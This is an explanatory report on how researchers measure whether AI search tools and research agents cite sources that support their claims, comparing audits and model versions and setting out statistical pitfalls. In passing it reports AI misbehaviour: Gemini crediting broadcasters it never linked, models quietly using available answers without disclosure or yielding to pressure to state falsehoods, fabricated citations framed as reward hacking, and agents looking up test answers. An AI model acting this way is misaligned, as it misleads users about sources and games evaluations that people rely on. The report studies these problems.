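Perplexity's agent scored 64.6% on citation quality when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.5% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5. With only Anthropic's search and code tools, Opus 4.6 scored 56.2% and Opus 4.5 scored 42.1%. The 20-point difference for Opus 4.5 shows how much the system around a model can affect its citation quality. Google's agent scored 51.5%, and OpenAI's two agents scored 45.8% and 42.5%.

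Perplexity drew the tasks from its own users' requests and then finished first in every category. It made the test harder for its own product by sampling requests that had left users dissatisfied and by having its experts revise any task on which its agent scored above 90%. It also rewrote the requests to add context and scope, because requests with more of both had tended to succeed on its service, and this may have helped its product. An outside group would need to repeat the comparison with other tasks to show whether Perplexity's lead holds generally.

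Absolute scores on *DRACO* also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. But all three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's stronger agent changed places below them.

### One claim in nine

The audits so far used research tasks, which few people give to AI. Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people, many of whom never asked for an AI answer. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an overview for 7,583 of them.

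The researchers used the model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to break the overviews into claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim. For example, one overview stated that AXS was selling tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival, but its sources named only other sellers. For another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its source said that the spacecraft would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

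The true rate could be lower, because the software didn't read social media pages or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the rate, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the software fetched them. Support in the climate category was only 48%.

Other choices made the test easier to pass. A claim counted as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview contained it, even in vaguer terms. The judge was probably not too harsh, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked and found the other two too generous.

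### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, gives an earlier baseline for medicine. It automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its medical statements. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most advanced model in the study was GPT-4 with retrieval. Its sources did not support 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

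*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes three things a patient needs to know about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the patient plans to do. Later medical audits have covered different parts of this list.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* mostly tests whether the model's references exist. It compared references on orthopaedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, an index of medical research, and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit on reliability, since a correct reference may be irrelevant to the claim it supports. But a small typing error counted as much as a wrong title, so some references marked incorrect may still have led to the right study.

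In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI overviews support the statements they are cited for. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations, and got overviews for 96% of them. They could compare 12,175 statements with their cited pages. HallOumi, Oumi's claim-checking model, classified 47.1% of the statements as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, human reviewers judged 67% to be supported, compared with 54% for HallOumi. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of all the statements, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake that appeared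 on none of the cited pages.

Among overviews that answered low-risk questions, 6% had no sources, compared with 18% for high-risk questions, where mistakes could do more harm. However, Agnoli and colleagues assigned the risk levels themselves, and the pattern was weaker among short questions.

The audit also compared support with medical quality, using criteria that physicians had written for each question. For these questions, well-supported overviews were no more likely to be medically sound than poorly supported ones. Overviews without sources earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39%. The model may have answered mainly from its training data, or Google may have attached the links afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell which.

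The cited pages scored slightly worse than Google's top five ordinary results on four of six standards for health websites. This roughly agrees with Xu and colleagues, who found that the sites cited by overviews were very slightly less credible than the top five results. The overviews' sites were more credible than those on the first page as a whole, but only when results far down the page were counted.

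### Why the figures differ

The two support figures for AI Overviews, 89% in the spring and about 57% in the autumn, are the hardest to reconcile. Google may have changed the product between the two audits, but the audits also differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

Harder questions seem to explain only a small part of the gap. About two-thirds of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports or entertainment, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case. Agnoli and colleagues think this difference in difficulty explains part of the gap, but in their own results support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. The subject of health can't explain the gap. In the spring audit, health had the highest support of all 19 categories, at 94.8%, although Google showed only 74 health overviews.

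The definition of support probably matters more. Suppose an overview cites eight pages and links a dosage to one that doesn't mention it, though another of the eight does. Xu and colleagues would count the dosage as supported because the evidence is somewhere in the list. Agnoli and colleagues would not, because a reader who follows the link won't find it. The judges add to the difference. HallOumi was stricter than the people who checked it, whereas *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* found Grok 4.1 Fast lenient.

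The result also depends on which statements are counted. Agnoli and colleagues' 47.1% covers only statements with links that they could check. The overviews contained another 4,996 factual statements with no link. If these count as failures, the share of supported statements drops to 33%.

In *DREAM* (2026), another evaluation of research agents, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 scored just 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely tied claims to particular sources. The same model reached 54% in an audit by Onweller and colleagues, who instructed it to cite and scored only the citations it gave. Tongyi Deep Research scored 1.0 for citation integrity in *DREAM* but ranked second of the three agents for factual accuracy.

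A longer report can contain more supported citations even if its accuracy is no better, so the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) recommends publishing report length alongside the number of supported citations. When the score depends on whether a whole answer is free of unsupported claims, longer answers are at a disadvantage because they have more room for errors.

### How small error rates add up

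If each claim in an answer has the same probability *p* of being supported, and mistakes occur independently, then the probability that all *n* claims are supported is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

Share of fully supported answers = *p*ⁿ

With 95% support per claim, an answer of 20 claims is fully supported about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Nearly two-thirds of such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. The table gives the share of fully supported answers for other combinations:

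| Support per claim | 5 claims | 13 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 88% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 51% | 36% | 8% |
| 89% | 56% | 22% | 10% | 0.3% |

For nine out of ten 20-claim answers to be fully supported, support per claim would have to reach about 99.5%.

Real mistakes tend to cluster, because a model that misreads one page may get several claims wrong at once, and some questions are harder than others. For a given error rate, clustering means that fewer answers contain a mistake. In the extreme case, a 5% error rate could come from one answer in 20 being entirely unsupported while the other 19 were fully supported. Mistakes could also be spread evenly. If every 20-claim answer had exactly one unsupported claim, the error rate would still be 5%, but no answer would be fully supported.

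AI Overviews fall between these extremes. They averaged about 13 claims each in Xu and colleagues' audit. If 89% of claims were supported and mistakes were independent, about 22% of overviews would be fully supported. The actual figure was 41.9%, partly because some overviews are much shorter than average and partly because mistakes were concentrated in certain overviews. The cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims in 205 overviews, including 64 in which they supported none.

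The SourceCheckup figures also suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If 30% of statements were unsupported and mistakes were independent, only 49% of two-statement answers would be fully supported. GPT-4 with retrieval did slightly better than that, even though medical answers usually contain more than two statements.

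## Cases in which a newer version cited less accurately

Showing whether citations are getting better or worse requires giving two versions the same test. In the few published comparisons of this kind, some newer versions cited more accurately and others less accurately. The clearest drop in accuracy was in Google's AI Overviews between October 2025 and February 2026.

### Google's AI Overviews before and after Gemini 3

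The New York Times asked Oumi to run the test after coming across HallOumi. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions with known answers. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which text-recognition software turned into text. The program then downloaded the cited pages and extracted the particular passages that most of Google's links lead to. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known one, and HallOumi++, a newer version of HallOumi, checked every claim in the overview against the cited passages.

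The test covered 4,326 searches in each round. As The Star reports the results, 85% of the answers were right in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. Among the right answers, the share that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives shares of all answers:

Right and supported, October: 85% × 63% ≈ 54%

Right and supported, February: 91% × 44% ≈ 40%

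Right but not fully supported, October: 85% × 37% ≈ 31%

Right but not fully supported, February: 91% × 56% ≈ 51%

So a user in February was more likely to get a right answer, but less likely to get one that the links could confirm.

Oumi's own account of the study differs in two ways. The 37% and 56% are shares of all the overviews, not just the correct ones, and they come from 158 questions, not 4,326:

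| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Right, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

On these figures, the share of right answers that were ungrounded rose from about 42% to about 60%, so the newspaper's wording made both versions look slightly better than they were. On either reading, the share of answers that were both right and supported fell by about 14 percentage points.

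The number of questions shrank because Oumi could check support only when Google showed an overview, every link in it led to a particular passage, and the program could find that passage. In February, 1,609 questions met these conditions, but only 158 met them in both rounds.

Both versions answered the same 158 questions, so harder questions can't explain the drop. The extra right answers in February can't explain it either, because even if all of them had been unsupported, they would account for only 5 of the 19 points by which right but unsupported answers increased. About 82 overviews were right and fully supported in October and about 60 in February, so the old version gave right, fully supported answers to at least 22 questions for which the new version didn't.

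Across all 1,609 questions, 39% of the overviews were right and fully supported, close to the February figure of 38% for the 158 questions. Oumi's account has no similar check for Gemini 2, so the October figure of 52% depends on the 158 questions alone. A 14-point fall on the same questions is probably too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What the comparison leaves open

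Google could have changed other parts of the product besides the model between the two rounds, and it isn't certain which models were running. The Star says that Gemini 2 answered "the most complex questions" in October, but doesn't specify which model answered the simpler ones. For February, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Search was probably running a Flash version of Gemini 3, a less capable variant. If so, the drop may be weak evidence of how accurately the strongest Gemini 3 model cites sources.

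The newer overviews may also have cited different pages. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of the 5,380 sources in the analysis, according to The Star. The overviews cited Facebook in 5% of accurate answers and 7% of inaccurate ones. But the article doesn't give separate figures for October and February, so it's unclear from this data whether the newer overviews used weaker pages.

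The test also counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was on the page but outside the passage Google linked to. This lowers both versions' scores, but not necessarily by the same amount. If Gemini 3's overviews linked to shorter passages or made more claims, fewer overviews would have passed even if the pages were just as good. The February overviews averaged about three claims each, and their cited passages supported 67% of the claims. Oumi doesn't report either figure for October.

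Others have observed that models trained to reason step by step make more unsupported statements, and Oumi guesses that something similar could explain the newer model's less accurate citations. Or the newer model may have relied more on memory. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time, so it could often be right without using any page. The published results can't distinguish these explanations from a change in the search system.

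### Google's objections and Oumi's interest

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked version of the benchmark, which keeps about a quarter of the questions.

The wrong answers in SimpleQA affect the accuracy figures, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong when the benchmark's answer is false. But the same wrong answers were used in October and February, so they can't easily explain a change between the two. If anything, they would make the improvement in accuracy look smaller, since a better model is more likely to give the true answer when the benchmark's is false. They matter even less to the support figures, because HallOumi++ compared the overview with the cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answers.

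Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions of the benchmark. That is a reasonable defence of the accuracy figures, but those scores count right answers and don't measure citation accuracy.

The objection about unrepresentative questions is stronger. The Decoder points out that OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access and selected only questions that at least one AI model got wrong. The questions are therefore harder than most searches, and the error rate on them doesn't apply to ordinary use. The Times nevertheless combined that error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate also assumes that nearly every search produces an overview, whereas Xu and colleagues got one for only 14% of the trending searches they tried.

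It is less clear whether the drop in support would also appear in everyday searches. Support might have held steady or risen for overviews on sports results or celebrities, and fallen for those on obscure facts. Xu and colleagues' audit began in March 2026, after the February round, so it provides no earlier figure for everyday searches. Google could settle the question by running both models on a sample of real searches with everything else held fixed.

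Google may also answer the same question differently a few seconds later, which adds noise to both rounds but doesn't by itself give either version an advantage.

The judge is a more serious concern, because it belongs to Oumi, the company that ran the test. Oumi sells tools for building specialised AI models and uses HallOumi to showcase them, so a finding that Google's answers need checking is good publicity for it. Its article about the study also offers new customers free credits. Oumi hadn't released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test with the same judge.

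People checked the judge by hand on only 25 accurate overviews, and Oumi reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Agnoli and colleagues later found the original HallOumi stricter than human reviewers on health questions. The small sample and this strictness cast some doubt on the level measured for each version. They cast less doubt on the drop between versions, because the same judge scored both and its maker had no obvious reason to prefer Gemini 2. An independent group with a different judge could still find a smaller drop.

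### Older and newer models of one family

Tests that hold more of the system fixed come closer to isolating the model. Onweller and colleagues gave every model in their audit the same instructions, and the audit happened to include three pairs of successive models. The audits by Rao and colleagues and by Perplexity, the maker of *DRACO*, also allow a few comparisons:

| Older and newer model | Measure | Older | Newer | Change in points |
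|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Pages that support the claim (Onweller and colleagues) | 76.8% | 54.2% | −22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Pages that support the claim (Onweller and colleagues) | 58.8% | 47.7% | −11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Pages that support the claim (Onweller and colleagues) | 51.8% | 58.7% | +6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with Anthropic's tools | Citation quality (*DRACO*) | 42.1% | 56.2% | +14.1 |
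| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in Perplexity's agent | Citation quality (*DRACO*) | 62.5% | 64.6% | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, with search | Links that work (Rao and colleagues) | 92.2% | 91.5% | −0.7 |

Citation accuracy fell more for Claude Opus than for Google's overviews. Part of the drop came from choosing worse pages, as the share of relevant pages fell from 95.7% to 83.9%. But the relevant pages also supported the claims less often. Assuming every page that supported a claim was also relevant, about 80% of Opus 4.5's relevant pages supported the claim, compared with about 65% of Opus 4.6's.

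GPT-5.4 cited working links and relevant pages slightly more often than GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell only because those pages contained the claim less often. A company that tested only for broken links and off-topic pages would have seen an improvement.

Claude Sonnet improved on all three measures from version 4.5 to 4.6, while Opus got worse. So newer models don't always cite less accurately, even within one company. Sonnet's gain is the least certain of the three changes, because the audit may have included few reports per model. Onweller and colleagues' instructions could also have suited some models better than others.

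The two results for Opus may disagree partly because *DRACO* mainly rewards citing primary sources. Opus 4.6 may have been better at choosing authoritative pages but worse at limiting its claims to what those pages supported. The set-ups also differed, and even within *DRACO* the newer model's lead shrank from 14 points with Anthropic's tools to 2 in Perplexity's agent.

In Rao and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly three times as many links as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks, and almost the same share of links worked for both. The test doesn't show whether the extra links supported the claims they were cited for.

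Progress on other kinds of error doesn't reliably predict progress on citations. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's in an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Yet in Onweller and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro's support score was only about three points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. Flash is a smaller model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the newer version.

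### Two rounds of news questions at the BBC

The BBC has the best evidence of improvement in everyday products. In December 2024 it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news, and its journalists rated the answers. It repeated the exercise in May and June 2025 with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part.

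The journalists rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and several other qualities as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For sourcing, they judged whether the source that the assistant provided supported the claims. Answers with no source could also count as having a significant issue, so the measure is broader than citation precision.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares the BBC's own ratings from the two rounds, 362 answers in the first and 237 in the second:

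| Answers with significant issues | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, all assistants | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy, all assistants | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context, all assistants | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing fact and opinion, all assistants | 12% | 3% |
| Sourcing, Copilot | 27% | 10% |
| Sourcing, Gemini | about 47% | 47% |

ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved on sourcing, and both were between 10% and 15% in the second round. The number of answers without a direct link to a specific page fell from 25 to one. The assistants also refused fewer questions, one instead of 13, so they didn't improve their scores by avoiding difficult subjects.

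Accuracy and sourcing again did not improve together. Gemini's rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, the largest improvement of the four products, and its rate of problems with context fell from 36% to 5%, but its sourcing hardly changed. ChatGPT and Perplexity improved in sourcing but not in accuracy.

ChatGPT's sourcing improved even though it used GPT-4o in both rounds. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o under the same name, or changed the search tool or the instructions around it. The BBC also switched from ChatGPT's Enterprise edition to the free one between the rounds, and from paid to free editions of Copilot and Perplexity. Free editions should do worse, if anything, so this switch is less likely to have caused the improvement.

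Other differences between the rounds make the exact figures less reliable. The second round used a new set of 30 core questions, plus some that the BBC added, and the EBU mentions small changes in method and definitions. An assistant's score for citing the BBC also depends on whether it can read the BBC's site. According to BBC News' *AI chatbots unable to accurately summarise news, BBC finds*, the broadcaster normally blocks AI chatbots but opened its site for the December 2024 tests.

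The BBC's own ratings show almost no change in Gemini's sourcing over six months. In the BBC's first round, about 47% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues. In the later international results, which cover all 22 broadcasters, 72% did. Comparing these two figures would falsely suggest that Gemini had become much worse, and the EBU warns against comparing the international results directly with the first round.

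The gap comes from how Gemini answered the other broadcasters. In the full set of core answers, 42% of Gemini's had no link to a specific page, and 54% made a claim about their sources that was wrong or unverifiable, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its list of causes to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their reporting where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by crediting them without finding their articles. The 72% therefore partly reflects how Gemini handled an unusual request.

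The EBU's study predates Gemini 3, so it is not evidence for or against the later drop in Google's overviews. The EBU was still relying on these 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Honesty tests at release

The EBU wants AI companies to publish such results regularly, for each language and market. Developers already publish test results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. If each card included the same citation test, readers could see a drop in accuracy without help from newspapers or broadcasters.

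Anthropic's (2026) public summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, describes five honesty tests, none of which scores web citations. The closest is a test of factual questions on 41 subjects, which the model had to answer without looking anything up. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. Because this test measures what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance, it can't show whether the model reports a web page correctly.

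In another test, Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks whose answers were already available, for instance in a newer version of the same software, and measured how often the model used such an answer without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did so less often than Sonnet 5. Using an answer without disclosing it resembles omitting a citation, since the user doesn't learn where the solution came from, but a model could improve at this and still attach the wrong links to a web answer.

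The remaining tests cover misleading behaviour in about 4,100 simulated sessions, false statements under pressure, and failure to admit hidden changes to code. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 on the second of these: it stuck to what it believed less often when pressed to say something false. The summary gives no reason for the decline.

The summary includes no citation test, so readers can't tell from it whether Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 5.5 cites web pages more accurately. Anthropic may still have such a test, because the summary covers only selected evaluations and refers readers to the full system card for the rest.

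## Telling a real decline from a change in measurement

A citation score can fall even when the model cites as accurately as before. The new version may attempt harder claims, the judge or the cited pages may have changed, or the drop may be due to chance. The examples below use invented numbers to show how large these effects can be.

### A different mix of claims

Some claims are easier to support than others. One page usually gives a museum's opening date, but a comparison of two museums' visitor numbers may need several. Suppose that a new version attempts more of the hard claims (invented numbers):

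| | Easy claims | Hard claims | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% of claims, 95% supported | 20% of claims, 60% supported | 88% |
| New version | 50% of claims, 96% supported | 50% of claims, 64% supported | 80% |

Old: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%

New: 0.50 × 96% + 0.50 × 64% = 80%

The new version scores higher on both kinds of claim, yet its overall score is 8 points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Asking both versions the same questions doesn't prevent it, because their answers can still contain different proportions of the two kinds of claim.

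The remedy is to sort the claims by kind and score both versions on the same mix. With the old mix, the new version would score 0.80 × 96% + 0.20 × 64% = 89.6%. This figure is better than the 80% for judging whether the model has become worse at citing. The 80% still matters to readers because they will see more unsupported claims than before.

The number of citations is a poor guide to whether the mix has changed. Onweller and colleagues found lower support among providers whose models cited more. In *Verified Misguidance*, by contrast, the share of citations that distorted their source fell from 35% to 28% as the number of citations per answer rose.

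### Errors by the judge

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out how a judge model's mistakes affect a score. If the judge accepts a share *a* of supported claims and a share *b* of unsupported ones, then on average:

Observed rate = true rate × *a* + (1 − true rate) × *b*

Take an invented judge that accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, and a true rate that falls from 90% to 85%:

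Before: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 20% = 83%

After: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% = 79.5%

This judge shrinks every difference to *a* − *b*, or 70%, of its true size, so a real fall of 5 points shows up as 3.5 points. An imperfect judge therefore makes a decline look smaller if its error rates stay the same.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

True rate = (observed rate − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

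Here, (83% − 20%) ÷ 70% gives back the 90%. But *a* and *b* have to be estimated from claims that people have labelled, and small samples give rough estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the margin of error to ±5 percentage points took about 200 human labels, even with unlimited machine verdicts.

Changing the judge between tests can lower the score even when citation accuracy hasn't changed. In another invented example, 90% of claims are supported in both versions, but a stricter judge scores the new one. This judge accepts 80% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, so the new score is 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 10% = 73%, 10 points below the old score of 83%.

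Real judges can differ by more than that. Leung and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini passed 49.2% of pairs of claims and links, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 28.4% of the same pairs. Even judges with similar totals may not be interchangeable. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two judges found 51% and 52% of 9,226 claims supported but disagreed on about a quarter of the individual claims.

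Updating a judge to the next version can also change the scores, in a direction that is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer judges from three model families score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient, while the newer Gemma judge was stricter on specially constructed test texts but not clearly so on the proposals. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 moved the marks by 133 points, about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. Replacing Amazon's Nova Lite with its successor moved them by 125 points in the opposite direction.

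Researchers sometimes have to change judges because companies withdraw old models. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) explains that when this happened, the research institute rescored the earlier answers with the new judges. One of the new judges was notably stricter, so comparing its scores with the old ones would have been misleading.

Even a single judge's standards can shift during a study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge that searched the web to check whether 31,980 references existed. It called 37% of the first 16,500 fabricated, 49% of the next 7,500 and 50% of the rest, although the mix of material had barely changed. If the judge had checked an old version's answers first and a new version's second, the new version would have looked about 12 points worse. Judging both versions' answers together in random order avoids this.

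The judge may also make different errors on different models, for instance if one paraphrases more. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology exam questions. For one judge, the difference *a* − *b* was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Fiedler shows that applying one model's error rates to both can make the better model look worse. People therefore need to label a sample from each version.

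### Chance and grouped claims

Any test covers only a sample of questions, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), when one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error. For a share *p* of *n* independent claims, the formula is:

Standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

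But mistakes tend to cluster, so claims in the same answer aren't independent. If each answer has *m* claims and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Suppose that each version writes 100 answers with 20 claims each, and support falls from 90% to 85%. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 claims carry only as much information as about 300 independent ones. The margin of error for the drop depends heavily on the method:

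| Method | Drop in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Treat all claims as independent | 5 ± 2.0 |
| Allow for claims grouped in answers | 5 ± 5.3 |
| Allow for grouping and compare question by question | 5 ± 3.8 |

The drop looks certain under the first method, but the second shows that it could be chance. The third method compares the two versions question by question, which removes some of the noise because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores.

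In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), having a model answer each question several times and averaging the results can let a paired comparison reveal differences several times smaller than it otherwise could.

Onweller and colleagues published no margins of error for their comparison of older and newer models. If they had only 30 reports per model, as their success rates suggest, and the same grouping as in the example, the margin would be about 13.5 points for Claude Opus's 22.6-point drop and about 14.5 points for GPT's 11.1-point drop. Chance could then explain the drop for GPT, but not the one for Opus. With all 130 questions, both margins would be less than half as wide, and chance would not explain either drop.

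Oumi's test of Google's overviews gave each overview a single verdict, so grouping isn't a problem there. Across the 158 questions, the newer version received about 22 fewer favorable verdicts than the older one. By McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, that drop is larger than chance would explain unless about 125 or more questions switched verdicts.

### Pages that change, vanish or refuse

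Researchers often download a cited page some time after the model read it, and by then its text may have changed. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that over 75% of web references in scholarly articles led to content that had changed since the citation.

Most changes to a cited page don't affect the claim it supports. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) revisited the sources of 6,156 claims from an expert-checked 2023 collection in October 2026. About 11% of the links were dead, and another 36% blocked the program or failed in other ways. Of the pages that had supported their claim and could still be read, only 5.8% no longer supported it.

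Even a small loss of supporting pages can distort a comparison if researchers wait longer to check one version's links than the other's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of each version's citations originally link to pages that support the claim. Researchers check the old version's links on the same day and the new version's months later, after 6% of the supporting pages have changed and no longer support the claim. The new version then scores 0.90 × 94% = 84.6%. If researchers had instead waited longer to check the old version's links, the same effect could have hidden a real decline.

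Blocked pages can do more damage. In another invented example, both versions have 90% support, but the old one takes 5% of its citations from sites that block automatic visitors and the new one takes 15%. If the researchers count blocked pages as unsupported:

Old: 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%

New: 0.85 × 90% = 76.5%

The new version seems 9 points worse only because it cites more sites that the checker can't read.

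Many of these failures are easy to miss. A web server sends the code 200 when a request succeeds, but about a fifth of the pages that Zhang's simple download program received with that code lacked the main content. Some were error messages or checks for bots, and others were empty templates that only a browser could fill in. Treating them all as the cited page would have raised the apparent loss of support from 5.8% to 21.9%.

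Leaving out unreadable pages is fairer, but it can still bias a comparison if those pages differ from the rest. In *Verified Misguidance*, only 58% of the distinct addresses the models cited were readable, and the unreadable ones were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites.

### Questions that leak into training

Test questions published online can end up in the text used to train later models. A model that has learned an answer this way may write it from memory and attach a page that only looks suitable. In an invented example, both versions score 85% for support on questions they haven't seen. But 30% of the test leaked into the new version's training text, and it scores only 60% on those questions. Its overall score falls to 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 60% = 77.5%, although it cites no worse than the old version on unseen questions.

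The same leak would raise the share of right answers, so it could produce the combination that Oumi found in Google's overviews. Oumi took its questions from a public collection, but its results can't show whether a leak affected them.

An agent can also find the answers online during the test. Naboulsi notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis now gives a score of zero to programming attempts that it flags for this kind of shortcut. New, private questions protect against both problems.

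### A test that separates the causes

When a company replaces its model and search tool together, a comparison of the two products can't show which change mattered. A crossed test tries all four combinations. The scores here are invented:

| | Old search tool | New search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 84% |
| New model | 87% | 78% |

The product's score falls by 10 points, from 88% to 78%. Changing only the model lowers the score by 1 point, and changing only the search tool lowers it by 4. The other 5 points are lost only when the new model and new tool are used together, so the whole drop can't be attributed to either one. The combination may do worse because the new tool returns longer texts that the new model handles badly.

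All four combinations should answer the same private questions, several times each. The researchers save every page as the model received it and judge the claims against those copies, so later changes to a page or blocked access to it don't affect the scores. A single version of one judge scores all the answers in random order, without being told which combination wrote them, and people check a sample from each combination. The results should show each kind of claim separately and compare the versions question by question, with margins of error that treat each question as one unit.

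It also helps to test the old version against itself. If two runs of the same version seem to differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind for changes in models' behaviour.

### How published comparisons measure up

The two comparisons with the clearest drops meet some of these conditions. *Verified Misguidance* meets others, but it compares different providers' models rather than successive versions:

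| Condition | Oumi | Onweller and colleagues | *Verified Misguidance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older and newer versions | Yes | Yes, three pairs | No |
| Same questions | Yes, 158 | Yes, though some reports failed | Yes, 11,200 |
| Model and search tool tested separately | No | No | No |
| Saved copies of pages | Downloaded in each round | Live pages | Yes, where readable |
| One judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

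Onweller and colleagues don't say whether all their models used the same search tool, so even the drops they report may not come from the models alone. In *Verified Misguidance*, differences between providers explain 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. The paper attributes this mainly to the providers' search systems, but models from one provider also share training methods. Only a test that runs each model with each search system could separate the two effects.

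*DRACO* comes closer to a crossed test because it ran both Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in each of two systems. The newer model's lead depended heavily on the system. However, the systems came from two companies and were not an older and a newer search tool from one company.

Other tests show that both the model and the system around it can greatly affect scores. On Guestrin Lab's *DeepScholar-Bench Leaderboard*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.495 for claim coverage, a measure similar to citation recall, in an openly available research system. OpenAI's own Deep Research, which the leaderboard also lists as running on o3, scored 0.138. In the open system, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.760 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.398.

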